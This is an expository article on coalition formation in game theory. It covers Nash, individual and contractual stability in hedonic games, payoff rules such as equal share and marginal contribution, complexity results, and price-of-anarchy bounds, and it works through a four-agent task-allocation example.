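# Nash stability and pairwise stability in distributed coalition formation

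## Agents, coalitions and rewards

In coalition formation, a set of agents, which may be people, firms, robots or computer programs, divides itself into teams. It is part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In distributed coalition formation, no central planner assigns the teams. Each agent compares its team with the others it could join and moves if another looks better. The process stops when nobody wants to change the division.

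A division of agents into coalitions is stable when no allowed move would benefit the agents making it, and the kinds of stability differ in who may move. A division is Nash stable if no single agent would gain by moving. It is pairwise stable if it is Nash stable and no two agents would gain by moving together. Applying either test requires defining exactly what counts as a move and what counts as a gain for an agent.

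### The model

There are $n$ agents and a set of tasks. A task is a labelled place where a coalition can form, such as a fire to put out or an area to map. Each agent chooses one task, and agents who choose the same task form a coalition. A partition, or coalition structure, assigns every agent to exactly one coalition. *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (Jang, Shin and Tsourdos, 2017) adds a "void task" with no reward, so that an idle agent also has a place in the partition.

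Every coalition earns a reward. The simplest kind is a size-only reward, which depends on the task and the number of agents on it, but not on who they are. Let $w_j(k)$ be the reward of task $j$ with $k$ agents on it, with $w_j(0)=0$. Marden and Roughgarden's *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation* gives an example in which vehicles attack targets, and the reward at a target is its worth multiplied by the probability that at least one vehicle destroys it. If the target is worth 10 and every vehicle succeeds with probability one half, then one vehicle yields 5, two yield 7.5 and three yield 8.75, so the reward is size-only. If the vehicles have different success probabilities, the reward also depends on which vehicles attack.

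The model also assumes that a coalition's reward does not depend on how the agents outside it are grouped. *Computational Coalition Formation*, by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, gives the counterexample of a market, where the price one coalition can charge for its service depends on which competitors have formed.

The team total is the sum of all coalitions' rewards, and cooperating agents aim to maximize it. In a move, one agent changes its task while all the others keep theirs. The agent needs no permission from the coalition it leaves or the one it joins. Jang and colleagues choose this kind of move because a robot only has to announce its new task, without negotiating, which reduces radio traffic.

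The running example has four identical agents, each of which chooses task A or task B. Task A gives a reward of 3, 5, 6 or 7 for one, two, three or four agents, so each extra agent adds something, though less than the first did. Task B gives nothing for one agent and 8 for two, three or four. There are 16 ways to assign the agents to the tasks, but because the agents are identical, only the number on each task matters, which leaves five cases. The notation (3,1) means three agents on A and one on B.

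| Partition (on A, on B) | Reward from A | Reward from B | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| (3,1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (2,2) | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| (1,3) | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| (0,4) | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The best partition is (2,2), with a team total of 13.

### Why search is hard in general

Reading the best partition off a table works for five rows. In the general problem any group of agents may have a value of its own, the groups carry no task labels, and the number of partitions explodes. To count them, single out one agent and choose which $k$ of the other $n-1$ stay out of its group; those $k$ can then split among themselves in any way. This gives the recurrence

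$$B_n=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}B_k,\qquad B_0=1,$$

whose solutions are the Bell numbers. Four agents have 15 partitions, ten agents have 115,975, and twenty have more than 51 trillion.

Some methods are faster than listing every partition, but they are still slow. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and Elkind and colleagues note that this holds even when an algorithm can look up the value of any coalition. The standard exact algorithm works upwards from small groups. For each group $C$, it compares the value of keeping $C$ whole with the best result of cutting $C$ in two and dividing each piece as well as possible, which it has computed in earlier steps. Each agent is either outside $C$, in the first piece or in the second, so the work grows as $3^n$ for $n$ agents. For twenty agents that is about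 3.5 billion combinations.

Approximating the optimum is also hard. To guarantee any fraction of it, a search must examine every possible coalition at least once, because a skipped coalition could be worth more than all the others together. The smallest search that does this covers the coalition of all agents and every split of the agents into two coalitions. That is $2^{n-1}$ partitions, or 512 for ten agents, and the best of them is only guaranteed to reach $1/n$ of the optimum.

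The planner's calculation is far easier when rewards depend only on coalition size. If every agent can take every task, the planner can treat the tasks one after another, recording the best total for each number of agents used so far. With $m$ tasks and $n$ agents this takes on the order of $mn^2$ steps, which is little work even for large swarms. But the planner must still collect the rewards of all tasks, compute the answer and tell each agent where to go. Marden and Roughgarden mention sensor networks in which this may be impossible because there are too many sensors, the area is too large or uncertain, or the need for stealth limits communication.

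### Why agents with a common goal compare individual payoffs

Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, observes that if every cooperating agent's utility is the total for the whole population, the agents don't need to decide how to share rewards and only have to search for the best partition. But an agent can judge a move by the team total only if it knows the entire assignment. In a swarm of 300 robots on 20 tasks, each robot would need the head count and reward schedule of all 20 tasks to calculate its own utility.

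Designers therefore give each agent a payoff that it can compute from local information, an approach called utility design. In *Distributed control and game design* (2019), an agent's payoff may depend only on the value of the resources it has selected, the number of agents that have selected the same ones, and a fixed rule that combines the two. To evaluate a move, the agent also needs to know the value of the task it might join and how many agents have selected it, but it can ignore every other task.

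Such a payoff is a signal for making decisions and need not involve money. *Compensation Design* (2026) contrasts utility design, where the designer picks the payoffs freely, with schemes that actually pay people, which must stay within a budget.

With local payoffs of this kind, the problem is a hedonic game, in which an agent cares only about the coalition it belongs to and not about how the remaining agents divide themselves. The name goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980), in which Drèze and Greenberg gave each individual a utility that depends on the goods the individual consumes and the group he or she belongs to. Bogomolnaia and Jackson dropped the goods in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002). In their version, each agent ranks all the coalitions that contain it, and the question is which partitions are stable under those rankings.

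When tasks are labelled, each agent ranks pairs of a task and a coalition, because the same three agents may be content on one task and not on another. If rewards depend only on coalition size, each agent ranks pairs of a task and a size, and the game is called an anonymous hedonic game. Jang and colleagues use this form for robots. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) applies the model to networks of agents built on language models.

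The team total itself does not fit the hedonic definition when there are three or more tasks. If two agents leave task B for task C, the team total changes for an agent on task A even though that agent's coalition stays the same.

### Three payoffs an agent may compare

A payoff rule sets the reward each agent compares when deciding whether to move. The simplest rule gives every agent the team total, but it has the information drawback just described.

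Equal share divides a coalition's entire reward equally among its members, so an agent on task $j$ with $k$ agents gets $w_j(k)/k$. Jang and colleagues use this rule in their simulations and subtract a cost for the distance each robot travels. An agent's share can fall while the coalition's reward is still rising. In one of their example tasks, the reward peaks at 60 with 15 robots, but a robot's share before travel costs is about 10.2 if it works alone and 4 in the group of 15.

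Besides being simple, equal share matches the Shapley value, a classic standard of fair division, when a task's reward depends only on the number of agents. An agent's Shapley value is the increase in reward it causes when it joins the coalition, averaged over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time. When only the number of agents matters, this increase depends only on the agent's position in the order. Every agent is equally likely to hold each position, so each agent's average is $w_j(k)/k$. With two agents on task B, the first to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 8, so each gets 4 on average. Marden and Roughgarden use this equivalence to analyse equal share as a special case of the Shapley value.

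Marginal contribution pays an agent its coalition's reward minus what the coalition would earn without it. With size-only rewards this is $w_j(k)-w_j(k-1)$. Its appeal lies in what happens when an agent leaves task $j$, which had $k$ agents, for task $l$, which had $m$. Only those two tasks are affected, and the team total changes by

$$\big[w_l(m+1)-w_l(m)\big]-\big[w_j(k)-w_j(k-1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the mover's marginal contribution to the new task, and the second is its marginal contribution to the old one. The agent's own gain therefore equals the team's gain, which *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) gives as the reason for designing payoffs this way. *Optimal Utility Design of Greedy Algorithms in Resource Allocation Games* (2022) arrives at the same rule by taking the team total and subtracting what the others would earn if the agent were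 absent. The agent's choice doesn't affect the subtracted amount, so the agent ranks tasks as it would by the team total, and the terms for distant tasks cancel. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), researchers in multi-agent learning call this quantity the "wonderful life utility" and use it for credit assignment, which means working out how much each learner contributed to a joint result.

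The table below gives equal share and marginal contribution for each number of agents on a task in the running example.

| Agents on the task | A: reward | A: equal share | A: marginal contribution | B: reward | B: equal share | B: marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.75 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

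Marginal contributions need not add up to the reward. At (2,2) the agents on A get 2 each and those on B get 8 each, for a sum of 20, but the team total is 13. If a third agent joins B, the coalition still earns 8, but each member gets 0 because any one of the three could leave without reducing the reward. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014), call such rules not budget-balanced. This does no harm when the agents are robots, but it would rule the scheme out for firms that expect to divide real income, unless somebody covered the difference.

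When the partition is (3,1) and an agent leaves A to join the lone agent on B, the team total rises from 6 to 13 and the agent's marginal contribution rises from 1 to 8, a gain of 7 in both cases. Its equal share rises from 2 to 4, a gain of only 2. The move raises the agent's reward under all three rules, but the change in equal share does not measure the team's gain, and for other moves in the same example it can have the opposite sign.

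## Testing a partition for Nash stability

Once each agent has a payoff to compare, testing a partition means going through the possible moves one at a time. Let $p_j(k)$ be the payoff of an agent on task $j$ when $k$ agents are there, itself included. A partition with $k_j$ agents on each task $j$ is Nash stable if

$$p_j(k_j)\;\ge\;p_l(k_l+1)$$

for every occupied task $j$ and every other task $l$. The left side is what an agent on $j$ gets now. The right side is what it would get after moving to $l$, and the extra 1 is the agent itself. If agents on the same task can have different payoffs, for instance because they travel different distances, the inequality must hold for each agent separately.

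Hasan, Gorce and Altman (2014), in *On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, state the condition for coalitions without task labels. A partition is Nash stable if every agent likes its own coalition at least as much as being alone or joining any other coalition in the partition.

The test runs as follows:

1. Take one agent and note its present payoff.
2. For every other task, calculate what the agent would get with one more agent there than now. Include tasks that nobody has chosen and, if agents may stay idle, the void task.
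3. If any of these payoffs is strictly higher than the present one, the partition is not Nash stable and the test ends.
4. Otherwise go on to the next agent. If no agent has a better alternative, the partition is Nash stable.

With 100 agents and 10 tasks, each agent has 9 alternatives, so the full test takes 900 comparisons, or 1,000 with a void task. If agents on the same task always have the same payoff, testing one agent per task is enough, which takes 90 comparisons. Each agent can also run its own comparisons, since it needs only its own payoffs and the current head counts.

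An agent's payoff from switching depends on the size of the group it joins, including the agent itself. At (1,3) in the running example, under equal share, each agent on B gets 2.67 and the lone agent on A gets 3. An agent that switched from B to A would get only 2.5, because two agents would then share A, so it would lose by switching. An agent that would get exactly the same elsewhere also stays, because only a strict gain counts.

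The table applies the test to the running example. Each entry gives an agent's payoff before and after the move, with gains in bold.

| Partition (on A, on B) | Equal share, A to B | Equal share, B to A | Marginal contribution, A to B | Marginal contribution, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 1.75 → 0 | no agent on B | 1 → 0 | no agent on B |
| (3,1) | **2 → 4** | **0 → 1.75** | **1 → 8** | **0 → 1** |
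| (2,2) | **2.5 → 2.67** | 4 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 8 → 1 |
| (1,3) | 3 → 2 | 2.67 → 2.5 | 3 → 0 | **0 → 2** |
| (0,4) | no agent on A | **2 → 3** | no agent on A | **0 → 3** |

The stable partitions are (4,0) and (1,3) under equal share, and (4,0) and (2,2) under marginal contribution. Of the 16 ways to assign the four agents, 5 are stable under equal share and 7 under marginal contribution. Whether a partition is stable therefore depends on the payoff rule. The best partition, (2,2), is unstable under equal share because an agent on A can gain one sixth of a point by leaving.

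Limits on coalition size change which moves to check. An agent cannot join a full coalition, but whether it may leave a coalition that would then be too small is less obvious. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) defines two versions of each kind of stability, one that allows such departures and one that does not. For example, a student may have to stay in a project group at its minimum size, while a selfish agent may not care what happens to the group it leaves. If every coalition must have at least two members, a Nash stable partition can contain agents who would rather be alone, because they are not allowed to be.

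### The link to Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. When tasks have labels, each agent's choice is its task, and a Nash stable partition is a Nash equilibrium. Karakaya (2011), in *Hedonic coalition formation games*, extends the link to coalitions without tasks. Each of the $n$ players picks one of $n+1$ labels, and players with the same label form a coalition. At least one label is always unused, so a player who wants to be alone can pick it. The Nash equilibria of this label game correspond to the Nash stable partitions.

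In this comparison, an agent considers what it would get if it moved and everyone else stayed put, ignoring how the others would react. Sung and Dimitrov (2005) call this kind of stability myopic in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*.

### Moves that need permission

In a Nash stable partition, no agent wants to move, even though it could do so without asking anyone. Other kinds of stability rule out some moves because other agents object. An agent objects only if the move would leave it strictly worse off. Karakaya illustrates the four possible rules with everyday cases.

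| Leaving | Joining | Kind of stability | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Nash | A citizen of one EU country moves to another |
| Free | Members must agree | Individual | A researcher leaves one team and seeks a place in another |
| Members must agree | Free | Contractual Nash | An army accepts volunteers but does not let them leave freely |
| Members must agree | Members must agree | Contractual individual | A criminal organization controls both entry and exit |

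Votes can also replace unanimous consent. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) sets one quota for the coalition an agent leaves and another for the coalition it joins. Each quota is the share of non-indifferent members who must favour the move. Quotas of zero give Nash stability, and quotas of one impose the strictest consent requirement.

Every permission requirement removes some moves, so it can only add stable partitions. A Nash stable partition therefore passes all four tests, and a partition that passes either the individual or the contractual Nash test also passes the contractual individual test. Sung and Dimitrov show how the tests differ in a three-player game. Their players' rankings follow if player 1 values player 2's company at 1 and player 3's at −2, players 2 and 3 value any companion at 1, and each player's payoff is the sum of its values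 for its companions, or 0 if it is alone.

| Partition | A move that would benefit the mover | Who objects | Kinds of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 joins 2 | Nobody | None |
| {1,3}, {2} | 2 joins 1 and 3 | Nobody | None |
| {1,2}, {3} | 3 joins 1 and 2 | 1, in the coalition that 3 joins | Individual, contractual individual |
| {1,2,3} | 1 leaves to be alone | 2 and 3, in the coalition that 1 leaves | Contractual Nash, contractual individual |
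| {1}, {2,3} | None | – | All four |

Jang and colleagues let their robots move after only announcing the move, because asking permission takes extra messages. Suppose an agent wants to leave one coalition of ten for another coalition of ten, and each request and each answer is one message. Getting consent from the new coalition takes 20 messages, getting it from the nine agents left behind takes 18, and getting both takes 38, all before the announcement. The answers also become invalid if either coalition changes in the meantime. Even without permission requests, messages in Jang and colleagues' method get longer as the number of agents grows, because each one carries the sender's view of the whole partition.

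When payoffs depend only on coalition size and all agents know the payoff rule, a mover can work out, without sending requests, whether a coalition would accept it. Under equal share in the running example, an agent moving from A to B at (2,2) would cut the payoff of each of the two agents already in B from 4 to 2.67. They would object, so (2,2) is individually stable but not Nash stable. Here a veto on newcomers makes the best partition stable, but (4,0) and (1,3) remain stable as well.

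A veto on newcomers can also leave agents stuck. If payoffs fall strictly with every extra agent, the members of every occupied task object to every newcomer, and agents can only move to empty tasks. For example, one agent may work alone on a task with a fixed reward of 30, shared equally among its members. An agent earning 2 elsewhere could earn 15 by joining, but the veto keeps it out. If agents instead always prefer larger groups, nobody objects to newcomers, so individual stability and Nash stability are the same, as Darmann, Elkind and colleagues (2014) point out in *Group Activity Selection Problem*.

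### When no stable partition exists

Some games have no Nash stable partition. The smallest example has two agents, a chaser who wants to be in a coalition of two and a loner who wants to be alone. If they are apart, the chaser gains by joining the loner, and if they are together, the loner gains by leaving. These are the only two partitions, so the game has no Nash stable partition. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, call this example "run-and-chase".

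Igarashi, Bredereck and Elkind (2017), in *On Parameterized Complexity of Group Activity Selection Problems on Social Networks*, describe the same situation with tasks and call it the stalker game. The loner accepts a task only if it works there alone, and the stalker only if exactly two agents are there. With a single task and the option of staying idle, their moves form a cycle. The loner starts the task, the stalker joins, the loner quits, the stalker, now alone, quits too, and the loner starts again. All four possible assignments occur in this cycle, so none is stable.

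This is consistent with the theorem that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, because that theorem lets players choose at random. If each agent picks one of two rooms by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by changing how it chooses. But a partition needs a definite choice from each agent, and here no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium.

Requiring either form of consent ends the chase between the two agents. If a coalition can refuse newcomers, the loner can turn the chaser away, and the partition with the agents apart is individually stable. If a coalition can refuse to release a member, the chaser can keep the loner from leaving, and the partition with the agents together is contractually Nash stable. If both are required, both partitions are stable.

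*Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) introduces a restriction that also ends the chase and requires no vote: an agent may not leave a coalition of two, because that would leave the other agent alone. The loner then cannot leave, so the partition with the agents together is stable.

In larger games, neither veto alone guarantees a stable partition. Sung and Dimitrov discuss a game with five players in a ring, where each player values the player before it at 2, the player after it at 1 and everyone else at −4. In any coalition of three or more, someone has a negative payoff and would rather be alone, so only pairs and single players can last. Five is odd, so at least one player is alone. Suppose the partition is {1}, {2,3}, {4,5}. Player 2 prefers player 1 to player 3, so it joins player 1, who welcomes it. Player 3 is now alone, and player 4 leaves player 5 to join it.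 The pairs keep breaking up in this way, and neighbours who are both alone join each other. Nobody refuses a newcomer in any of these moves, so the game has no individually stable partition.

A veto on leaving produces a stable partition in this game, but a bad one. If all five players are together, each gets 2 + 1 − 4 − 4 = −5 and would rather be alone. But each has two neighbours who value its company and would veto its departure, so the coalition is contractually Nash stable.

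Another of their games has no stable partition even with the veto on leaving. Player 1 dislikes player 3, player 2 dislikes player 1, and player 3 dislikes player 2, each at −2. All three value player 4 at 1, and every other value is 0. Each of the three wants to be with player 4, but no two of them can stay there together, because one dislikes the other and leaves. Nobody values players 1, 2 or 3 positively, so nobody vetoes their leaving.

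A contractually individually stable partition, where both the coalition a player leaves and the one it joins must consent to a move, exists in every hedonic game. One can be found by starting from any partition and making permitted moves until none remain. Each move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off. A player belongs to one of $2^{n-1}$ possible coalitions, so its payoff can rise at most $2^{n-1}-1$ times. The process therefore ends after at most $n(2^{n-1}-1)$ moves, which is 5,110 for ten players. This argument assumes that every move leads to another permissible partition. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues found that, under size limits, even this kind of stability can fail if players may leave a coalition when doing so takes it below the minimum size.

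A game can lack a Nash stable partition even without hostile preferences. Hasan and colleagues give a four-player example in which each coalition divides its gains from cooperation equally. Player 1 produces a gain of about 0.9 with any one of the others but only about 0.3 with any two of them, and every coalition without player 1 loses value. When player 1 is in a pair, a third player gains by joining, because its share rises from zero to about 0.09. Player 1 then leaves to pair up with the fourth player, and another player joins them in turn. In their setting, every game with fewer than four players has a Nash stable partition.

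In this game the reward depends on who is in the coalition. A Nash stable partition always exists when payoffs depend only on the task and the number of agents on it and are the same for every agent, as in the running example. Payoffs that depend only on coalition size do not guarantee one if agents rank the sizes differently. According to *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018), *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* contains a counterexample in which each agent has an ideal size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it.

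### Testing is easy, but finding out whether a stable partition exists is hard

The test remains fast in large games. In an additive game, where a player's payoff is the sum of its values for its companions, *Computational Complexity in Additive Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2008) bounds the work by about $n^3$ steps, because there are $n$ players, at most $n$ coalitions to compare for each player, and at most $n$ values to add up for each coalition. Testing for individual stability takes about $n^4$ steps, because it also requires checking whether the members of the new coalition object. By contrast, testing whether any group of players could gain by forming a new coalition is co-NP-complete in the same games, so nobody knows a fast general method.

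Deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is much harder than checking whether a given partition is stable. For additive games, the existence problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but that a "yes" answer can be verified quickly by testing a stable partition.

Sung and Dimitrov's hardness proof uses the chase as its building block. It starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some triples from a given list cover every element of a set exactly once. For the elements a to f and the triples {a,b,c}, {c,d,e} and {d,e,f}, the answer is yes, using {a,b,c} and {d,e,f}.

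The proof creates a loner and a chaser for every element and a host for every triple. A chaser values the loner for its element at 16, the host of any triple containing its element at 13, and each other chaser whose element shares a triple with its own at 2. Hosts assign positive values to the chasers from their triple. All other values between different players are strongly negative.

A chaser in a coalition with a host and the other two chasers from that host's triple gets 13 + 2 + 2 = 17, so it has no incentive to chase its loner. If either of the other two chasers is missing, it gets at most 15 and leaves to chase its loner. Without a host, it gets at most 12 from other chasers, because each element appears in at most three triples. A partition can therefore be Nash stable only if every chaser is in a coalition with its complete triple and host. Since each chaser belongs to only one coalition,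 these triples cover every element exactly once. Conversely, every exact cover gives a stable partition. A fast algorithm for deciding whether a stable partition exists would therefore also decide whether an exact cover exists.

Restricting the payoffs often doesn't help:

- Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, proved that the problem remains hard when the values between players take only one positive and one negative number, provided that the negative number is at least as large in absolute terms. They also proved hardness for contractual Nash stability.
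- Brandl, Brandt and Strobel obtained NP-completeness for Nash and individual stability in fractional hedonic games, where a player's payoff is the average value of its coalition's members.
- Ballester (2004), in *NP-completeness in hedonic games*, found that the difficulty arises even when players judge coalitions only by size.
- Darmann and colleagues' activity problem, in which agents have their own preferences over pairs of a task and a group size, is NP-complete too.

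In games where an agent either approves or disapproves of each coalition size, finding a Nash stable partition is NP-hard if agents may approve up to four sizes, but *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games* (2019) proves that there is a fast method if each agent approves exactly one. Contractual individual stability is the easy case among the four rules, because a stable partition always exists and, in additive games, a fast algorithm finds one.

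When there are few tasks and the payoff for each task depends only on the number of agents on it, one can search directly for a Nash stable partition, even if the agents' preferences differ. One fixes a head count for every task. These counts determine each agent's present payoff and its payoff after any move, and therefore the tasks on which it would be content to stay. A standard matching algorithm can then check whether the agents can fill the tasks to these counts, with each agent on a task where it would be content to stay. If they can, the resulting partition is Nash stable; otherwise, one tries the next set of counts.

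With 100 agents and 10 tasks, testing one partition takes 900 comparisons, but there are more than four trillion sets of head counts. Igarashi and colleagues proved that finding a Nash stable partition is W[1]-hard in the number of tasks, so it is unlikely that any algorithm can keep that number out of the exponent of its running time.

These results concern the worst case and rely on carefully constructed games, so Bullinger and Kraiczy studied additive games in which each agent's value for each other agent is a random number between −1 and 1. As the number of agents grows, the probability that a Nash stable partition exists tends to zero. Yet with high probability a fast algorithm finds a partition that is both individually stable and contractually Nash stable. If the random values are positive on average, then in large games every agent's values for the others very likely add up to a positive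 total. Nobody would then rather be alone, so the coalition of all agents is Nash stable.

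## Why moves that help one agent can miss the best partition

Nash stability depends only on what each agent would gain by moving, so a partition can be Nash stable even if its team total is far below the best possible. In the running example, the best partition is (2,2), with a total of 13. But the agents may stop at (4,0), with a total of 7, or, under equal share, at (1,3), with a total of 11.

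These two failures have different causes. At (4,0), any move by one agent would lower the team total, and only two agents moving together could raise it. At (1,3), one agent could raise the total to 13 by moving from B to A, but it would receive less under equal share.

### When only a joint move would help

Suppose two agents leave (4,0) for task B, one after the other. The first departure cuts A's reward from 7 to 6 and earns nothing on B, so the total falls to 6. The second cuts A's reward to 5 but earns 8 on B, so the total rises to 13. No agent benefits from moving first, because its payoff would drop to 0.

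The loss can be arbitrarily large. If B yielded 80 instead of 8 once it had two agents, a lone agent there would still get nothing, so (4,0) would still be stable. The team would get 7 out of a possible 85.

Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, give an example without a task that needs a minimum crew. Four people stand in a line, and each neighbouring pair can run a joint project and split its value. Each outer project is worth 1 whatever anyone does. The middle project is worth a huge amount if both partners put all their effort into it, and nothing otherwise. If the two people in the middle both work on their outer projects, neither gains by switching alone.

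A shared budget can block single moves too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic Distributed Learning Approach for Heterogeneous-cost Task Allocation with Budget Constraints*, study agents with different skills and costs, whose combined cost may not exceed a fixed budget. Once the team has spent the budget, an idle agent cannot join a task, even if it is cheaper and more capable than an agent already there. Yang and colleagues therefore let two agents exchange places. In simulations with 150 to 900 agents, this raised the average total over ten runs by 12 to 29 per cent. With 150 agents, the average rose from 803.5 to 1,034.9. The agents in these tests received their marginal contributions, so the gain did not come from correcting a misleading payoff.

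### When the payoff rule rewards a harmful move

The best partition is (2,2), but under equal share an agent on A gains by moving to B. The table gives every agent's share before and after the move.

| Agent | Share at (2,2) | Share at (1,3) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that moves from A to B | 2.5 | 2.67 | +0.17 |
| The agent that stays on A | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| First agent already on B | 4 | 2.67 | −1.33 |
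| Second agent already on B | 4 | 2.67 | −1.33 |
| Team total | 13 | 11 | −2 |

Task B earns 8 with either two or three agents, so the third agent to join adds nothing. Its share of 2.67 comes entirely from the other two agents' shares. The joining agent counts that 2.67 as a gain and ignores what the others lose.

The same distortion then keeps the agents at (1,3), because an agent that went back to A would get 2.5 instead of 2.67.

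### Why marginal contribution removes one cause and not the other

Under marginal contribution the mover's gain always equals the change in the team total. The introduction showed this for size-only rewards, but it holds for any reward function. Let $W(P)$ be the team total of partition $P$, and let $P_{-i}$ be the same partition with agent $i$ removed. Agent $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i(P)=W(P)-W(P_{-i}).$$

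Now let agent $i$ move while everyone else stays put, which turns $P$ into $P'$. The two partitions differ only in where $i$ is, so removing $i$ from either one leaves the same arrangement, $P'_{-i}=P_{-i}$. The subtracted terms therefore cancel:

$$u_i(P')-u_i(P)=W(P')-W(P).$$

The proof holds for any $W$, so a coalition's reward may depend on who is in it, fall as it grows, or depend on how the other agents are grouped. If each coalition's reward depends only on its own members, $u_i(P)$ is the marginal contribution defined in the introduction. Yang and colleagues prove the identity for agents with different skills and costs, and *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* credits the payoff rule to Wolpert and Tumer.

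The team total is thus a potential function, a single number for the whole partition that rises with every improving move. An agent moves exactly when doing so raises the total, so no agent leaves a best partition. In the running example, (2,2) becomes stable and (1,3) stops being stable.

At (4,0), however, nothing changes. A partition is stable under marginal contribution if no single move can raise its total, and no single move from (4,0) can, whether B's value with two agents is 8 or 80.

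### Price of anarchy and price of stability

Two ratios measure the shortfall. The price of anarchy compares the best team total with that of the worst stable partition, and the price of stability compares it with that of the best stable partition:

$$\text{price of anarchy}=\frac{\text{best total}}{\text{total of the worst stable partition}},\qquad \text{price of stability}=\frac{\text{best total}}{\text{total of the best stable partition}}.$$

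Both ratios are at least 1, and a ratio of 1 means no loss. Bachrach and colleagues trace the study of worst-case equilibria to a 1999 paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou. The ratios for the running example are as follows.

| Payoff rule | B pays two or more agents | Worst stable total | Best stable total | Best total | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 8 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 1.86 | 1.18 |
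| Marginal contribution | 8 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 1.86 | 1 |
| Equal share | 80 | 7 | 80 | 85 | 12.14 | 1.06 |
| Marginal contribution | 80 | 7 | 85 | 85 | 12.14 | 1 |

A price of stability above 1 is always caused by the payoff rule. It means that no best partition is stable, so in each one some agent gains by moving even though the total value cannot rise. Under marginal contribution, no agent can gain by leaving a best partition, so the price of stability is 1 in every game. A price of anarchy above 1 can come from the payoff rule or from agents moving one at a time, which can leave them in a partition that only a joint move would improve.

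The price of anarchy for a class of games is the worst value among its games. Many papers invert the ratio and divide the worst stable total by the best total, so their guarantee of "one half" is a price of anarchy of 2 here.

### A guarantee of half the optimum

Jang and colleagues prove that a Nash stable partition earns at least half of the best total if two conditions hold:

1. A coalition's reward, meaning the sum of its members' payoffs, never falls when an agent joins.
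2. Payoffs are decreasing, meaning that an agent's payoff on a task never rises as more agents join. Jang and colleagues call this condition SPAO, for "single-peaked at one", because every agent would most like to have the task to itself.

Task A in the running example meets both conditions under equal share. Task B violates the second, because an agent's share rises from 0 to 4 when a partner joins.

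The proof compares a stable partition, with total $\hat V$, to a best partition, with total $V^*$, by combining them into one arrangement. Every agent stays where the stable partition puts it. If the best partition puts an agent on a different task, a copy of that agent is added to that task. The total of this combined arrangement is $V^+$.

1. Every task now has all the agents that the best partition gives it, and possibly more. Since rewards never fall as agents join, $V^*\le V^+$.
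2. The original agents are on the same tasks as before, with at least as much company. Since payoffs are decreasing, the originals together get at most $\hat V$.
3. A copy on task $l$ shares it with all $k_l$ agents that the stable partition puts there. Its payoff is therefore at most $p_l(k_l+1)$, which is what the real agent would get by moving to $l$ alone. Because the partition is stable, that is no more than the agent gets now. Each agent has at most one copy, and no agent's present payoff is negative, since it could idle for 0. The copies together therefore also get at most $\hat V$.
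4. Adding the two groups gives $V^*\le V^+\le 2\hat V$.

If B yields 80, the third step fails. Copies of two agents on B would earn 40 each, but an agent that moved there alone would earn 0, so stability does not limit what the copies earn.

The proof considers each agent separately, so it allows payoffs to differ between agents, such as when robots travel different distances. The first condition then applies to rewards after travel costs. A distant robot that adds little to a task but has a high travel cost can violate that condition, even if the task's reward before costs keeps growing.

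For games outside the two conditions, Jang and colleagues derive a bound that one can calculate for a given stable partition. It says that the partition earns at least the fraction $\hat V/(\hat V+\lambda)$ of the best total, where

$$\lambda=\sum_j \max_{i,k}\; k\,\big[p_{ij}(k)-p_{ij}(q_{ij})\big].$$

Here $p_{ij}(k)$ is agent $i$'s payoff on task $j$ with $k$ agents, and $q_{ij}$ is the number of agents task $j$ would have if agent $i$ were on it and no other agent moved. Each term estimates the most a task could yield beyond what its present payoffs suggest.

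At (4,0) under equal share, each of the four agents on A gets 1.75, for a total of 7. Two agents alone on A would get 2.5 each, or 1.5 more in total, which is the largest difference for any group size. On B, an agent arriving alone would get 0 while a pair would get 8 in total, so the term for B is 8. The sum $\lambda$ is 9.5, and the bound is 7/16.5, or 42 per cent. The true ratio is 7/13, or 54 per cent. If the pair on B would get 80 instead, the bound necessarily drops, to 8 per cent.

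### A game that nearly reaches the half

In an example with ten agents and ten tasks, one large task has a total reward of 10, however many agents are on it, and each of the nine small tasks has a total reward of 1. Under equal share, both of the theorem's conditions hold.

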